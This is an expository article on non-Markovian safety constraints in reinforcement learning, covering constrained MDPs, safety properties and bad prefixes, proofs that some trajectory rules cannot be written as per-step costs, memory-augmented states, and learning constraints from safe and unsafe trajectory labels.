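# Non-Markovian safety constraints in reinforcement learning: judging safety over whole trajectories

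## What is a non-Markovian safety constraint?

A safety constraint is non-Markovian if whether an agent has violated it depends on what happened earlier in a run, not only on the current state and action. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it a high total numerical reward. Researchers usually represent safety as a second number, called a cost, which the agent incurs at each step and has to keep low. This works for a rule such as "do not touch the wall", but much less well for "do not let the room stay hot", because a single temperature reading cannot show whether the room has stayed hot.

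The hot room example comes from *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* (2023), in which Low, Kumar and Sanner train a controller to keep the room cool. The controller sets the flow of warm air into several connected rooms, and its designer wants each of them between 20°C and 23.5°C. Unknown to the designer, one of the rooms houses servers and should stay below 21°C. Harm occurs only when that room is above its limit for two steps in a row. Low, Kumar and Sanner call such harm a negative side effect, meaning an undesired effect of the agent's behaviour that the designer's model left out.

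### States, costs and the constrained problem

At each time step, the controller observes a state (the room temperatures) and picks an action (a setting of the air flow). It then receives a reward for that step, which is higher the closer the rooms are to the middle of the desired range. The controller chooses actions using a policy $\pi$, which gives the probability of each action in each state. A complete run produces a trajectory, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots)$. A prefix is the part of a trajectory from its start up to some step.

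This setup is a Markov decision process if the state has the Markov property, meaning that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), treats this as a restriction on the state rather than on the process, so the state has to include every aspect of the past that makes a difference to the future. Room temperature alone may not be enough. If the walls soak up heat, a room at 20.8°C after a long spell of heating will drift differently from one at 20.8°C after a cold night, so the designer has to add the temperature of the walls to the state.

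A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost $C(s,a)$ for each state and action, and a limit $b$ on the total. The agent has to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} C(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le b ,$$

where $R$ is the reward, $T$ the number of steps in a run, and $\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}$ the average over the trajectories that the policy produces. Many versions also discount later steps by a factor slightly below one. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, analysed the problem for expected total cost, and much of safe reinforcement learning has kept this form. It takes two things for granted, as Low, Kumar and Sanner point out. Somebody must be able to write $C$ down in numbers, and the harm must add up step by step. A cost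 that looks only at the current state and action is a Markovian cost.

The usual way to solve a CMDP is to fold the constraint into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight $\lambda \ge 0$. The agent maximises its reward minus $\lambda$ times the amount by which the average total cost exceeds $b$. The weight is updated more slowly than the policy. After each batch of runs, $\lambda$ changes by a small step size times (measured average cost minus $b$), but it never drops below zero. With $b = 5$ and a step size of 0.01, a batch with an average cost of 8 raises $\lambda$ by 0.03, and a batch with an average of 4 lowers it by 0.01. The weight therefore rises while the policy breaks the constraint, until the penalty outweighs what the agent gains by breaking it, and falls when the average cost is below $b$. This means the designer doesn't have to guess in advance how to weigh safety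 against reward. However, the agent violates the constraint during training, because $\lambda$ rises only in response to violations. The method also guarantees only a local optimum, which need not be the best policy.

### A verdict on the whole trajectory

In one short run of the heating controller, the server room's temperature readings are 20.6, 20.8, 21.3 and 20.7°C. In another, they are 20.6, 21.2, 21.3 and 20.7°C. At the third step, the other rooms' temperatures and the air flow the controller picks are also the same in both runs. In the first run, this step is the only hot reading, so the run satisfies the constraint. In the second, the room was already too hot one step earlier, so the same state and action complete a violation. An inspector who saw only the third step could not tell the runs apart.

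It is therefore natural to judge the whole trajectory. Write $\Psi(\tau) = 1$ if a trajectory is safe and $\Psi(\tau) = 0$ if it is not. The constraint is non-Markovian when checking each state and action on its own is not enough to determine $\Psi(\tau)$. A cap on the total number of hot steps in a run is one example, although every hot step adds the same amount, so a running total is enough to check it. The server-room rule is harder to express because no choice of values for $C(s,a)$ reproduces it exactly, a claim that needs its own proof.

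Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, count a trajectory as safe only if every segment of it is safe. The segment that makes a trajectory unsafe is two steps long in the server room example, but it may span the whole day when the constraint caps total hot time.

Whether a rule is Markovian depends on both the rule and what the state includes. If the designer stored the previous temperature reading in the state, the current state would show whether the room had been hot for two readings in a row, and the server-room rule would become Markovian. This is the same fix as adding the temperature of the walls. It requires knowing in advance which part of the past matters, and the designer in this example didn't know there was a server room.

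### Dynamics, rules and memory

History can matter in several ways. The walls that soak up heat affect the dynamics, or what happens next, whereas the server-room limit defines what is acceptable. A room can have Markovian physics, with the next temperature depending only on the present state and the air flow, and still be subject to a rule that depends on the previous step. In Low and Kumar's setting, the transition probabilities have the usual form $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, while the safety labels depend on the trajectory.

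Memory is a feature of the policy. An ordinary policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, chooses an action $a$ from the current state $s$, while a policy with memory, $\pi(a \mid s, h)$, also uses a vector $h$ that summarizes the trajectory so far.

A policy without memory can sometimes satisfy a rule about history. A controller that cools hard whenever the server room reads above 21°C will satisfy the rule without any record of the past, provided that one step of cooling is enough. But in another rule from the 2023 paper, a robot crosses a field with a dirty zone, and the run is clean only if the robot spends fewer than two steps in the zone. A robot at the edge may enter if it has not been inside before, and must stay out if it has. It cannot tell which case applies from its position alone. Without memory, it can either avoid the zone altogether, and perhaps lose reward by the detour, or enter and risk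 breaking the rule. In their experiments, Low and Kumar found that a policy without the summary vector did not fully comply with the constraint.

### Safety properties and bad prefixes

Computer scientists were reasoning about whole histories well before reinforcement learning researchers were. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided the properties one has to prove about a program into two types. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must. In his first example, one process puts messages into a buffer and another takes them out. The safety property is that the first never writes to a full buffer and the second never reads from an empty one. Owicki and Lamport (1982) phrased the distinction in the way that became common, with safety meaning that something bad never happens and liveness meaning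 that something good eventually does.

Alpern and Schneider (1985) define safety properties formally in *Defining Liveness*. They model an execution as an infinite sequence of states, $\sigma$, and a property $P$ as a set of such sequences. $P$ is a safety property if every $\sigma$ outside $P$ has a finite prefix $\sigma_i$, consisting of its first $i$ states, such that every infinite continuation of $\sigma_i$ is also outside $P$. Every violation therefore happens at an identifiable point, after which no continuation can undo it. Kupferman and Vardi (2010) call $\sigma_i$ a bad prefix in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*.

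The server-room rule fits this definition. In the second run above, the readings 20.6, 21.2, 21.3 form a bad prefix, since later cooling can't undo two hot steps in a row. The prefix is also minimal, because without its last reading it could still have grown into an acceptable run. Every extension of a bad prefix is also bad. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025), a method for learning from safe and unsafe labels, builds on the same idea under the name "monotone violation", meaning that a trajectory that has become unsafe stays unsafe. A cap on total cost behaves this way as long as no step has a negative cost, since a later negative cost could bring the total back under the cap.

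Lamport's later definition of safety excludes some rules that compare neighbouring steps, because it also requires that a property still hold when a state is repeated ("stuttering"). The server-room rule fails this requirement, since repeating a single reading of 21.3°C turns a harmless run into a violation. Alpern and Schneider discuss a similar case, the rule that a variable must differ in any two successive states, and think that it should count as a safety property. Their definition fits better here, because a repeated state in a heating controller means that more time has passed with the servers hot, which is what the rule is about.

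Unlike a safety property, a liveness property has no bad prefixes, because no finite record can show that it has been violated. In an example from *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025), a lift must eventually go to every floor where somebody has called it. However long a passenger has been waiting, the lift may still come. Adding a deadline of, say, two minutes turns the requirement into a safety property, because a record of two minutes without a lift is a bad prefix.

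Some requirements combine safety and liveness, such as "The controller must at some point run a self-test, and the server room must not be hot before then." Its bad prefixes are those with a hot reading before any test. But a controller that keeps the room cool forever and never runs the test also violates the requirement, and no finite record can show this. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a designer can always split such a requirement into one of each.

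Training runs are finite, so "eventually" means "before the run ends", which is a deadline. Formally, even a requirement to achieve something therefore becomes a safety property, though its bad prefix may be the entire trajectory. In practice, it matters how people judge unfinished runs. Suppose a server room must be back at 20°C by closing time. Someone who marks a prefix as unsafe because the room is not yet at 20°C will have to change the mark to safe once it gets there, which violates the assumption of monotone violation. Low, Gong and Kumar use a label of 1 to mean "not yet violated", so the prefix keeps that label until closing time and the assumption holds.

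### Average cost and the share of unsafe trajectories

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes safe reinforcement learning as ensuring that safety properties hold. That description is right for a rule about a single run. The CMDP constraint is different because it limits an average over runs, which no single trajectory can satisfy or violate.

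With only safe and unsafe verdicts to go on, the obvious alternative is to limit how often things go wrong. Low, Gong and Kumar require

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[\Psi(\tau)] \ge d .$$

Since $\Psi$ is either 0 or 1, its average is the share of trajectories that are safe, and $d$ is the minimum share required. With $d = 0.9$, at least nine in ten trajectories must be safe.

A policy can satisfy one of the two constraints and violate the other, even when both use the same cost. Suppose each hot step costs 1, regardless of order. The limit is $b = 3$, a run is safe if it has at most three hot steps, and the required safe rate is 0.9.

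| Policy | Hot steps per run | Average cost (limit 3) | Share of safe runs (at least 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none in half of the runs, 5 in the other half | 2.5, within the limit | 50%, too low |
| B | none in 95% of the runs, 100 in the other 5% | 5, over the limit | 95%, high enough |

Policy A overheats the servers slightly every second day, but a limit on the average alone would allow it because its good days offset its bad ones. Policy B occasionally overheats the room severely, but a required safe rate alone would allow it because this happens so rarely.

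A strict enough limit on the average cost does give some control over the share of unsafe runs. By Markov's inequality, which holds for any nonnegative quantity, the share of runs whose cost exceeds $b$ is at most the average cost divided by $b$. To guarantee a safe rate of 0.9 this way, the designer would have to lower the average to 0.3 hot steps per run, a tenth of $b$. This requirement can be far stricter than necessary, since policy B averages 5 hot steps per run and still meets the safe rate.

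The safe rate is practical because it needs no units. The right value of $b$ depends on the cost's scale and the run's length, whereas a safe rate of 90% means the same thing in a server room and on a road. But the safe rate ignores severity, so a run with four hot steps counts the same as a run with a hundred. Low, Kumar and Sanner partly address this by sorting trajectories into categories, such as mild and severe, and setting a separate tolerated share for each. A designer could then accept a mild lapse in one run in twenty and a severe one in at most one in a thousand.

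## Why can some safety rules not be written as a cost on each step?

The server-room rule depends on the previous temperature reading. Other rules depend on events further back, or depend on the past in a different way. For some rules a better sensor is enough, but more often the agent needs a record of what has happened.

### How the past enters a rule

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) mentions a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept going, smearing the mess through the house. Suppose the robot's state consists of its position and battery level. Crossing the living-room carpet is then the same state and action whether the wheels are clean or dirty, although it does harm only if they are dirty. The trajectory distinguishes the two cases because it shows whether the robot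 drove through the mess earlier. If the state also included a reading from a sensor that detects dirt on the wheels, "do not cross the carpet with dirty wheels" would become a Markovian rule.

Under EU rules, a lorry driver must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving, so nine hours of driving in a day can be legal or illegal depending on when the driver takes the break. You can't tell whether a driver has followed this rule by looking at the lorry and the road at a single moment, which is why lorries carry a tachograph, a device that records driving time.

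| What the verdict depends on | Example | What somebody has to remember |
|---|---|---|
| A variable missing from the state | A robot vacuum cleaner must not cross a carpet with dirty wheels | Whether the wheels are dirty |
| A count or dose within a time window | An adult may take at most eight 500 mg paracetamol tablets in 24 hours | The time of each tablet in the last 24 hours |
| The order of events | Cutting raw chicken and then salad on one board is unsafe, while salad and then chicken is fine | Whether raw meat has touched the board since the last wash |
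| A run of consecutive steps | A lorry driver must stop after four and a half hours without a break | Driving time since the last full break |
| An earlier act that excuses a later one | A train driver may pass a red signal if the signaller has authorised it | Whether the driver holds an authorisation for this signal |

The rows are not sharply separated. If a quick test could detect bacteria on the chopping board, for instance, that example would move from the row for order of events to the row for missing variables.

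### Side effects that the model leaves out

The vacuum cleaner's trail is a negative side effect, like the overheated servers. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) defines such effects with a function $N(\zeta, E)$, the probability that the side effect occurs when the agent follows trajectory $\zeta$ in environment $E$. A side effect is Markovian if it shows immediately after a single action in a single state. In the paper's main example, a robot has to push a box to another place as quickly as possible. Its model includes how long each push takes, but the designer overlooked the rug, so the robot pushes the box straight across the rug and dirties it. This side effect is Markovian because each push over the rug dirties it immediately.

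More careful design would only partly help, because products end up in places where nobody tested them. Robot vacuum cleaners were already in use in Asia when it emerged that one could lock onto the hair of a person lying on the floor, as happened to a sleeping woman in South Korea. People also differ in what they mind, and a model that contained every detail would be too large to plan with.

When the state is incomplete, harm depends on the state, the action and some variable $z$ that the model lacks. History then matters because past states and actions carry information about $z$. If they determine $z$ fully, as the vacuum cleaner's route determines whether its wheels are dirty, the trajectory determines whether harm occurred. If they determine it only in part, the trajectory gives only a probability of harm, which $N$ allows for. Saisubramanian and colleagues also describe a self-driving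 car that speeds through puddles and splashes pedestrians. If the car's state leaves out pedestrians, its route so far gives little information about whether anybody is standing beside the next puddle. Adding memory won't fix that model, because the car needs to detect pedestrians.

Saisubramanian and colleagues correct the agent's behaviour by having it learn a penalty for the side effect from human feedback and then plan again with the penalty as a second objective. They restrict this method to side effects that appear immediately after an action. Low and colleagues object that the learned penalties still add up step by step, like the cost in a CMDP. Penalties that add up this way cannot enforce the server-room rule.

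### Four runs that no cost can sort

H denotes a step when the server room is hot, meaning above 21°C, and C denotes a step when it is cooler. Everything else, including the controller's chosen air flow, is the same at every step. Server load varies at random, so any sequence of H and C can occur. A run is unsafe if the room is hot for two steps in a row, so among four-step runs, HCHC and CHCH are safe, while HHCC and CCHH are unsafe.

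Suppose somebody has found a cost that sorts these runs correctly, so that safe runs have a total of at most $b$ and unsafe runs a total above $b$. The cost may even change with time. Let $c_t(H)$ and $c_t(C)$ be the costs of a hot and a cool step at time $t$, and $J$ the total for a run. The safe pair contains one H and one C at every position, and so does the unsafe pair. Therefore

$$J(HCHC) + J(CHCH) \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{4}\big[c_t(H)+c_t(C)\big] \;=\; J(HHCC) + J(CCHH).$$

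The left side is at most $2b$ because both of its runs are safe, and the right side is more than $2b$ because both of its runs are unsafe. But the two sides are equal, so no such cost exists. The argument still holds with discounting, which only multiplies $c_t$ by a factor that depends on $t$, because $c_t$ can already depend on $t$ in any way. It also holds for negative costs, because it doesn't use the sign of $c_t$.

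A designer who insists on a per-step cost has to choose which mistakes to accept. Of the 16 possible runs of four steps, eight are safe. If each hot step costs 1 and the limit is 1, five of the safe runs are allowed and the other three, HCHC, CHCH and HCCH, are rejected. A limit of 2 allows all eight, but also allows HHCC, CHHC and CCHH, which damage the servers. The number of hot steps a safe run can contain grows with its length, reaching 24 in a run of 48 steps, while two consecutive hot steps are still enough to make a run unsafe.

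A cost that depends on the next state as well as the current one can penalize a hot step that follows another, but the same problem returns if harm occurs only after three hot steps in a row. HHCCHHC and CHHCCHH are then safe, while HHHCCHC and CHCCHHH are unsafe. At every position, the safe pair contains the same two transitions as the unsafe pair, so the two pairs again have equal total costs.

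The other option is to use several costs, each with its own limit. For each pair of neighbouring steps, the designer could define a cost that adds 1 for heat at each of the two steps, and set its limit at 1. A four-step run that respects all three limits is safe. However, a day of 48 steps needs 47 such costs, and every run has to respect every limit. A constrained Markov decision process limits averages over runs, so a policy that produces HHCC half of the time and CCCC the other half would pass, because the cost for the first two steps is 2 in HHCC and 0 in CCCC, which averages to exactly 1.

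### What Markovian rewards can express

Rewards have the same limitation. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three ways a designer might define a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies from better to worse, or an ordering of trajectories. Either ordering may be partial, leaving some pairs unranked. For each kind of task, the paper proves that some environments have tasks that no Markovian reward can express. "Every safe trajectory ranks above every unsafe one" is an ordering of trajectories, and the four runs above show that sometimes no Markovian reward can produce it.

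One of their examples is the rule "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Always going left or always going up is acceptable, but switching between them is not. A smaller example has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. Two policies do this. If both are optimal, then either action is optimal in either state, so the policies that repeat an action are optimal too. As in the argument about hot and cool steps, recombining parts of two good behaviours gives a bad one, and a sum over the parts can't be used to tell them apart.

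Such cases also occur when the acceptable policies are chosen at random. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, using 200 sets for each experimental setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markovian reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. For a finite environment that the designer knows completely, their algorithm decides in polynomial time whether a suitable reward exists and, if so, constructs one. Even if a task has a suitable reward in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both.

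Using several rewards at once removes part of the limitation. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), every set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some collection of Markovian rewards. The paper left extending this result to preferences among trajectories for future work.

Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single reward can rank all policies the same way as an objective combining several rewards only if that objective amounts to a weighted sum of them. A constraint does not, except in degenerate cases such as a limit that every policy meets. Suppose the cost limit is 5 and there are three policies: P with reward 10 and cost 4, Q with reward 11 and cost 5, and R with reward 30 and cost 6. The constraint puts Q first, P second and R last, because R exceeds the limit. No fixed penalty per unit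 of cost can produce this ranking, since it would have to be below 1 to rank Q above P and above 19 to rank Q above R. This problem arises even with Markovian costs, and it is one reason safe reinforcement learning keeps the constraint separate and adjusts the Lagrange multiplier during training.

Another of their theorems applies to harm that isn't proportional to the total cost. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markovian rewards put all conceivable trajectories in the same order, then the total of one is a rescaled and shifted version of the total of the other. A designer therefore can't convert a cost that counts hot steps into another Markovian cost whose total is, say, the square of the first total. Without discounting, the first three hot steps would have to bring the new total to 1, 4 and then 9. They would have to add 1, 3 and 5, so the amount each step adds would depend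 on how many hot steps came before it.

These results are about whether a reward can rank policies correctly, which is a stricter standard than whether it can produce the desired behaviour. Skalse and Abate note that some Markovian reward makes any given deterministic policy optimal if the policy depends only on the current state. For example, a cost on each step can train a heating controller that never lets the server room exceed 21°C. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter standard because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. This seems the right standard for safety, since an agent in training spends most of its time on imperfect policies.

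The theorem on rescaled totals covers all conceivable trajectories, including ones that the environment rules out. An exception arises in a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state. A reward can then transform the total in any way, because the current state already identifies the whole history. This suggests the usual remedy, which is to include the relevant history in the state.

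### Adding memory to the state

Any rule about a finite run becomes Markovian if the state stores enough of the past. For the server room, a counter with three values is enough. It starts at 0, and each step changes it as follows.

| Counter before the step | After a hot step | After a cool step |
|---|---|---|
| 0: the previous step was cool | 1 | 0 |
| 1: the previous step was hot | 2 | 0 |
| 2: the rule is already broken | 2 | 2 |

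In HCHC the counter goes through 1, 0, 1, 0, and in HHCC through 1, 2, 2, 2. The designer now sets a cost of 1 for a hot step that begins with the counter at 1, and a cost of 0 for every other step. This cost depends only on the enlarged state. A run incurs it at most once, because the counter never leaves 2, so the average total cost equals the share of unsafe runs. To require that a share $d$ of the runs be safe, the designer sets $b = 1 - d$, and the problem is again an ordinary constrained Markov decision process. This form of memory is a small automaton, which methods based on temporal logic rely on.

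Control engineers use the same trick for joint chance constraints, which require that the state stay inside a safe set for the entire run with at least a given probability. Each state is either inside or outside the set, but the probability is for the whole run, so it is not a sum over steps. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that one binary variable, which records whether the run has ever left the safe set, is enough.

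Once the flag is set, nothing later in the run can make the constraint any worse, so the policy is free to do whatever minimises cost. The heating controller could leave the servers hot all day after one violation in the morning. Schmid and colleagues simulated a delivery robot that had to reach its target safely with a probability of 0.6 while using little energy. Under the standard formulation, the robot sometimes gave up on the delivery, because a failed run used little energy, and otherwise took a long safe route. Their alternative counts only the energy used in safe runs. It needs one further variable, the energy used so far, and it lowered the average energy use of a successful delivery from 21.8 to 19.7 over 1,000 simulations. Because this objective ignores the costs of failed runs, it suits crashes better than overheated rooms, where conditions after a violation still matter.

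A running total can also serve as the memory. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining cost budget to the state and reshapes the objective, so that the agent can aim to satisfy the constraint with probability one rather than on average. With a budget of three hot steps, the added variable starts at 3 and falls by 1 with each hot step. If it falls below zero, a large penalty replaces the usual reward. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can run on the enlarged problem. A policy that takes the remaining budget as an input can also carry over to a different limit, since a tighter limit only lowers the starting value.

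Tracking the remaining budget makes a cap on the total Markovian, but it doesn't do this for the server-room rule, because HCHC and HHCC both use two hot steps and leave the same budget. *Sauté RL* also starts from a known cost per step, which the four runs rule out for that rule.

### The price of a window

The three-value counter needs little memory because a single cool step resets it. Rules about a time window need more. Suppose a warehouse robot may leave its marked lane at most three times in any 20 steps. If the limit applied to the whole run, a counter from 0 to 3 plus a value for "broken" would be enough. With a window, old exits drop out of the count, so the memory has to record when each one happened. The direct solution is to store a flag for each of the last 19 steps, 1 for an exit and 0 otherwise, and combine them with the current step. That gives $2^{19} = 524{,}288$ possible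 memories, and a planner that works from a table needs an entry for each combination of memory and robot position.

Many of these memories are unnecessary. The number with at most three exits is

$$\binom{19}{0}+\binom{19}{1}+\binom{19}{2}+\binom{19}{3} = 1+19+171+969 = 1{,}160,$$

and all the others mean that the robot has already broken the rule, so one value can stand for the lot. If the window grows to 40 steps, the number of possible memories rises to about 550 billion, but only 9,920 of them have three exits or fewer. A designer who knows the rule can therefore save a great deal. If the limit rises along with the window, to half of its steps for example, the saving largely disappears.

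*Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints* (Hosseini, Abbasi-Yadkori and Vakili, 2026) covers the general case for a simpler learning problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks an action and receives a noisy reward that is linear in the action. Every block of $w$ consecutive actions must belong to a permitted set. With $m$ possible actions, storing the last $w-1$ choices gives $m^{w-1}$ possible histories, and straightforward planning over $T$ rounds takes time proportional to $T m^w$.

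Their bound on the reward lost while learning does not grow exponentially with $w$, and for many common constraints it grows only linearly. This is because the reward in their setting depends on the same few unknown numbers whatever the history, and the learner knows exactly how each action changes the history. The bound assumes, however, that the learner can solve the planning problem exactly, and that problem still grows exponentially with $w$. A heating controller has a harder task because it must also learn how the rooms respond.

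An experiment on video recommendations shows how memory can help a learner follow a safety rule. The rule limited how often each category could appear within any recent window. Over 5,000 rounds, a method that used Lagrange multipliers to penalise violations broke the rule about 4,163 times on average, only slightly less than the 4,241 times for a method that ignored it. A method that checked the stored window before every recommendation never broke the rule, and it earned the same average reward as the penalty method, 0.488. The setting was easy for a method with memory, though, because the window contained only the learner's own actions, which it could record without error, and the learner had the rule from the start.

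Neural networks reduce the problem of size because they can take 19 flags as 19 additional inputs, without a separate entry for each combination. But a network still has to generalise to combinations that rarely or never occurred in training, and those may be the ones that matter for a safety rule. Similarly, rewards over arbitrary histories become harder to learn as the history grows, which is partly why Abel and colleagues chose to study Markovian rewards.

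### Knowing what to remember

Not knowing the details of the rule is a bigger obstacle than size. To build the three-value counter, the designer has to know which room matters, that its limit is 21°C, that harm comes from consecutive hot steps rather than their total, and that two in a row are enough to cause it. The designer of the heating system knew none of this, and a mistake about any of it would make the counter track the wrong thing.

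Low and colleagues argue against enlarging the state. The extra variables can make the agent's main task harder to solve, and a changed state requires new data and another round of evaluation, and could introduce new risks. The main problem is that nobody knows in advance what kinds of side effect the agent will have. Keeping the complete history would avoid having to choose which variables to add, but the memory would grow with every step, and the designer would still have no cost to attach to it. Either a person has to work out which features of the temperature readings make a run harmful, or a learning algorithm has to find them and form its own memory. The algorithm needs examples to do this, which can come from the building's daily temperature logs and a technician who knows on which days the servers failed.

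## What does a safe or unsafe label on a trajectory tell a learner?

A trajectory label is a category, such as safe or unsafe, that a person or a monitoring program assigns to a whole trajectory or a prefix of one. For example, a technician might go through a building's temperature logs and mark each day as "fine" or "servers failed". The technician can do this without knowing the safety rule or scoring individual steps.

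Low and Kumar argue that costs are probably no easier to design than rewards, which engineers often get wrong, but that a person or a program can recognise an unsafe pattern in a trajectory fairly easily. An operator can collect labels after deployment, as failures emerge, or beforehand in a simulator, where an unsafe run harms nobody. The runs don't have to be good ones. Low, Kumar and Sanner labelled runs from the training of a policy that ignored side effects, much as an operator would go back through the logs after a failure.

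### Leaving the lane

Low, Gong and Kumar illustrate the difficulty of pricing each step with a car that leaves its lane. A driver may have to do so to avoid a pothole or an animal, and at low speed that is acceptable. The same deviation at high speed on a clear road is not. Suppose a passenger judges four rides:

| What happened | Speed | Time off the lane | Distance off the lane | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
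| Steered round a pothole | 30 km/h | 4 s | 33 m | Acceptable |
| Steered round a deer | 80 km/h | 3 s | 67 m | Acceptable |
| Drifted on a clear road in heavy rain | 60 km/h | 2 s | 33 m | Unacceptable |
| Drifted on a clear, dry road | 120 km/h | 2 s | 67 m | Unacceptable |

A cap on time off the lane fails here, because both acceptable rides spent longer off it than the unacceptable ones. A cap on distance fails too, because each distance occurs in one acceptable ride and one unacceptable ride. The passenger had no trouble judging all four rides, whereas a designer who added the size of the pothole, the behaviour of the animal and the weather to the specification would need a number for each. Low, Gong and Kumar also warn that an over-engineered specification could have unintended consequences of its own.

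Much of the difficulty here lies in assigning the right cost to each step rather than in remembering earlier steps. If the car's state included the obstacle, the speed and the weather, some per-step cost function might reproduce the passenger's judgments. But the past also matters, because a car that has just passed a pothole is still briefly out of its lane with a clear road ahead, and only the preceding seconds explain why.

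### Three labelling schemes

Low and his co-authors have used three labelling schemes, which differ in what a person labels and what the learner may assume about the labels.

In Low, Kumar and Sanner's severity-category scheme, a person sorts complete trajectories into mutually exclusive classes by the worst thing that happened in each. In the server room, two or three consecutive hot steps count as mild and four or more as severe. A day with one stretch of two hot steps and another of five is therefore severe, while a day with six separate stretches of two is mild. The scheme requires no assumptions about unfinished runs.

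Low and Kumar use segment labels, where a person marks stretches of any length as safe or unsafe. They assume that a trajectory is safe only if every segment of it is safe, which makes a safe label very informative. A day of 48 steps contains $48 \cdot 49 / 2 = 1{,}176$ segments, including the whole day, and a single safe label on the day implies that all of them are safe.

Low, Gong and Kumar use prefix labels. Each labelled stretch begins at the start of the run and is marked either "not yet violated" or "violated". The learner assumes monotone violation, meaning that once a prefix is labelled "violated", every longer prefix of that run is too.

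The assumption behind segment labels is stronger than monotone violation. It implies monotone violation because any run that extends an unsafe run contains that unsafe run as a segment. The converse does not hold, because monotone violation puts no condition on segments that start partway through a run.

That difference matters when an earlier act excuses a later one. Suppose a robot has to push a box across a carpet and first lays down a protective sheet. The whole run is safe. Now suppose someone judges only the second half, in which the robot pushes the box. If the robot's state does not record the sheet, this segment looks exactly like an unprotected push. Labeling it unsafe would make the whole run unsafe, but labeling it safe is also wrong, because an identical segment from a run without a sheet would have to be unsafe. Low and Kumar's safety model can't tell the two cases apart either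 when it receives such a segment, because it starts each one with an empty memory. Prefix labels handle this case because every prefix that contains the push also contains the laying of the sheet.

Repairs can make labels contradict monotone violation. Suppose a robot spills water at step 10 and mops it up at step 20, and its owner cares only about the state of the floor. The owner would label the prefix up to step 15 as violated and the prefix up to step 25 as fine. Low, Gong and Kumar's model cannot represent this, because by design its predicted probability of safety never rises as a run continues. If both labels carry equal weight, the model fits them best by giving each prefix a probability of one half. The owner can avoid the conflict by labeling whether the robot has spilled anything so far, or by judging the floor only at the end of the shift.

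| Case | Severity categories | Segment labels | Prefix labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hot steps in a row | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Sheet laid before the push | Fits | Conflict, if somebody judges the push alone | Fits |
| Spill mopped up later | Fits | Conflict | Conflict, unless the owner changes the question |

Severity categories assume so little that they fit every case, but this also means a learner can't infer anything about the morning from the category for a complete day. The stronger assumptions let a learner infer more from each label, but a designer should check them against the rule before relying on them. Monotone violation seems a reasonable assumption for most physical damage.

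### What a label leaves out

An unsafe label shows that a violation happened, but not when. If the prefix up to step 20 is safe and the prefix up to step 40 is not, the first violation happened between steps 21 and 40. In Low, Gong and Kumar's longer tasks, which last 500 or 1,000 steps, the learner received a label for every twentieth step of a selected run, so one "labelled trajectory" of 1,000 steps can carry 50 labels. Under monotone violation, an annotator only has to note the interval in which the run first became unsafe, which determines all 50 labels. An annotator could even find the exact step by answering about ten yes-or-no questions about whether a prefix is safe, each halving the remaining stretch.

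The time of a violation does not identify its cause. In the server room, the second hot reading completes the violation, but the controller may have caused it several steps earlier by letting in too much warm air. Under a cap of 25 seconds off the lane, the 26th second breaks the rule, but each of the previous 25 contributed just as much. The learner has to infer the cause by comparing many runs with and without the suspected step.

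The label also doesn't show how far a run was from the limit. A ride that spends 25 seconds off the lane is labeled safe, just like one that never leaves it, and a ride that spends 26 seconds off the lane is labeled unsafe, just like one that spends 500. If two nearly identical runs have opposite labels, the learner can infer that the limit lies between them, but this requires examples close to the limit.

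### Why labels do not determine the cost or the threshold

Even if the passenger's labels came from a hidden cost $C$ and a hidden threshold $b$, with a run safe exactly when $\sum_t C(s_t,a_t) \le b$, no number of labels would reveal both. Multiplying the cost and the threshold by the same positive number leaves every label unchanged, so a cost of 1 per hot step with a limit of 3 is indistinguishable from a cost of 10 with a limit of 30. Adding the same constant to every run's total cost and to the threshold also leaves every label unchanged.

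Low, Gong and Kumar ran into the second ambiguity with a simple baseline that learns a cost $\hat C$ and a threshold $\hat b$ together. It predicts that a run is safe with probability

$$\sigma\Big(\hat b - \sum_t \hat C(s_t,a_t)\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} ,$$

and a constant added to both terms cancels. They suspect that this contributed to the baseline's erratic results. On a task with a simulated one-legged robot and a true limit of 25, its policies had an average cost of 284, with a standard deviation of 289 across training runs. RLSF, an earlier method for learning costs from feedback, assumes that the threshold is known.

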